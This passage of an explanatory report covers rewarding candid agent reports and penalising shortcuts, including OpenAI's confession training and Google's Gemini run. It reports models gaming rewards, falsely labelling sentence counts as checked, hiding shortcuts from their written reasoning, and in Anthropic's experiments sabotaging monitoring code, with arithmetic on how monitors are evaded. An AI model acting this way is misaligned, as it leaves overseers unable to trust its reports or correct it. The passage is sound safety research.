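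Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate 2,500 scripts written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These scripts had all run without an error, so this stage did use evidence from real runs. The table shows how many projects in Repo2Run's collection each version of the model set up at least once in five attempts. It also shows how many tasks each version solved at least once in ten attempts on Terminal-Bench, a broader test of command-line work.

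| | Repo2Run (420 projects) | Terminal-Bench (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 32 | 8 |
| Predicted reward only | 77 | 9 |
| Imitation only | 98 | 2 |
| Both stages (PIPer) | 103 | 4 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 106 | 45 |

Training with the predicted reward more than doubled the original model's result on Repo2Run, so even a reward based on guesses can improve a model. But it raised the result by only five projects when the model had already learned from scripts that ran. Only the versions trained by imitation scored lower on Terminal-Bench, and with so few successes, the difference could be partly due to chance.

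The Repo2Run projects were new to the model, but success there meant only that the tests loaded. The reward had a similar weakness, because even a judge that predicted the import scan perfectly would give full reward to a script that created empty files with the right names. PIPer also doesn't show how training affects the checks a model builds for itself, because the model couldn't run anything before submitting its script.

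### Rewarding candid reports

An agent that cannot build a better check can still disclose that its check is weak, but admitting this may lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this problem. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, a further message asked it for a confession, a separate report on how well the answer complied with the instructions. The confession lists every explicit and implicit requirement, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties.

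A second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model earns a reward for turning itself in and keeps whatever it gained from the bad behaviour. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure in 25% of the training and ordinary task training in the rest.

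In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without counting properly, and one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. These labels resemble a weak self-built check because they make the letter look verified. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of violations that the model failed to confess is higher. For example, it would be about 9% if the model had broken instructions in half of the cases.

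OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge to score both its answers and its confessions. During training, the answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would satisfy the judge. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

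Confessions would probably work better for the faults in the signup service that the agent knows about. It could report that it used SQLite and sent no mail, but not that it misunderstood "the same e-mail address". Almost all of the violations that OpenAI's model failed to confess came from confusion or unnoticed mistakes. Agents in FeatureArc rarely noticed the errors they had inherited from earlier stages, so a more candid agent would still have had nothing to report. A reward for listing uncertainties could also produce so many caveats that users stop reading them.

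Agents' ordinary reports could be scored too, with FaithDetector supplying the reward. But training on that reward might teach an agent to make more of the unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses.

A developer could instead ask the agent for the probability *p* that its work will pass the hidden tests, and deduct

(*p* − *y*)²

from its reward, where *y* is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. In FeatureArc, about 53% of stages that ended on a passing self-test were right. An agent that claimed certainty after every such pass would lose an average of 0.47, while one that always answered 53% would lose 0.25. Always giving the same answer is honest on average, but it doesn't tell a user which work to check. The deduction also has to be small compared with the reward for working software. If success earned less than 0.47 in this example, the agent would score higher by delivering something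 certain to fail and predicting 0%.

### Penalising shortcuts

A penalty discourages shortcuts only if they are detected often enough. Suppose a shortcut raises an agent's chance of earning a reward of 1 from 50% to 90%, and a monitor catches one shortcut in five and deducts 1. The agent averages 0.5 without the shortcut and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with it. The monitor would have to catch more than 40% of shortcuts for the agent to earn more reward by avoiding them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from a similar analysis that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor.

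Google observed something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

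During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

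The 61% refers to vocabulary, not to the number of shortcuts the model discussed. If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 11 of the 100, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned therefore fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

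Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The size of the effect may differ for other companies' models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to leave out any mention of a shortcut.

The shortcuts in Google's run are a broader category than self-built checks, and an agent can build a misleading check without hacking anything. Google's run, OpenAI's confession training and PIPer did not train an agent directly against misleading self-built checks, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to such checks.

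The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on an agent's notes to find weak checks. In the table experiment, one of GPT-5.5's notes revealed a plan to build only what the tests could observe. If a developer penalised notes like that one, the agent might stop writing them and still leave the library unfinished. It would be safer to base the penalty on an audit of the library's code, which would expose the problem whatever the notes contained.

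Training shouldn't penalise every stand-in, because some tests need one, such as a test of how code handles a time-out from a bank's service. It could instead penalise an agent for replacing a service that was available, or for not mentioning the replacement in its report. The training program can check for both in the record of commands and files, without reading the agent's reasoning.

In Anthropic's earlier experiments, models that learned to game their rewards also began to hide their goals and sabotage code meant to monitor them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. To prevent this wider misbehaviour, Anthropic has tried telling models during training that cheating is allowed, instead of penalising it, a method called inoculation prompting. This doesn't remove the reward for the original shortcut, so an agent trained this way could still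 learn to prefer easy tests.
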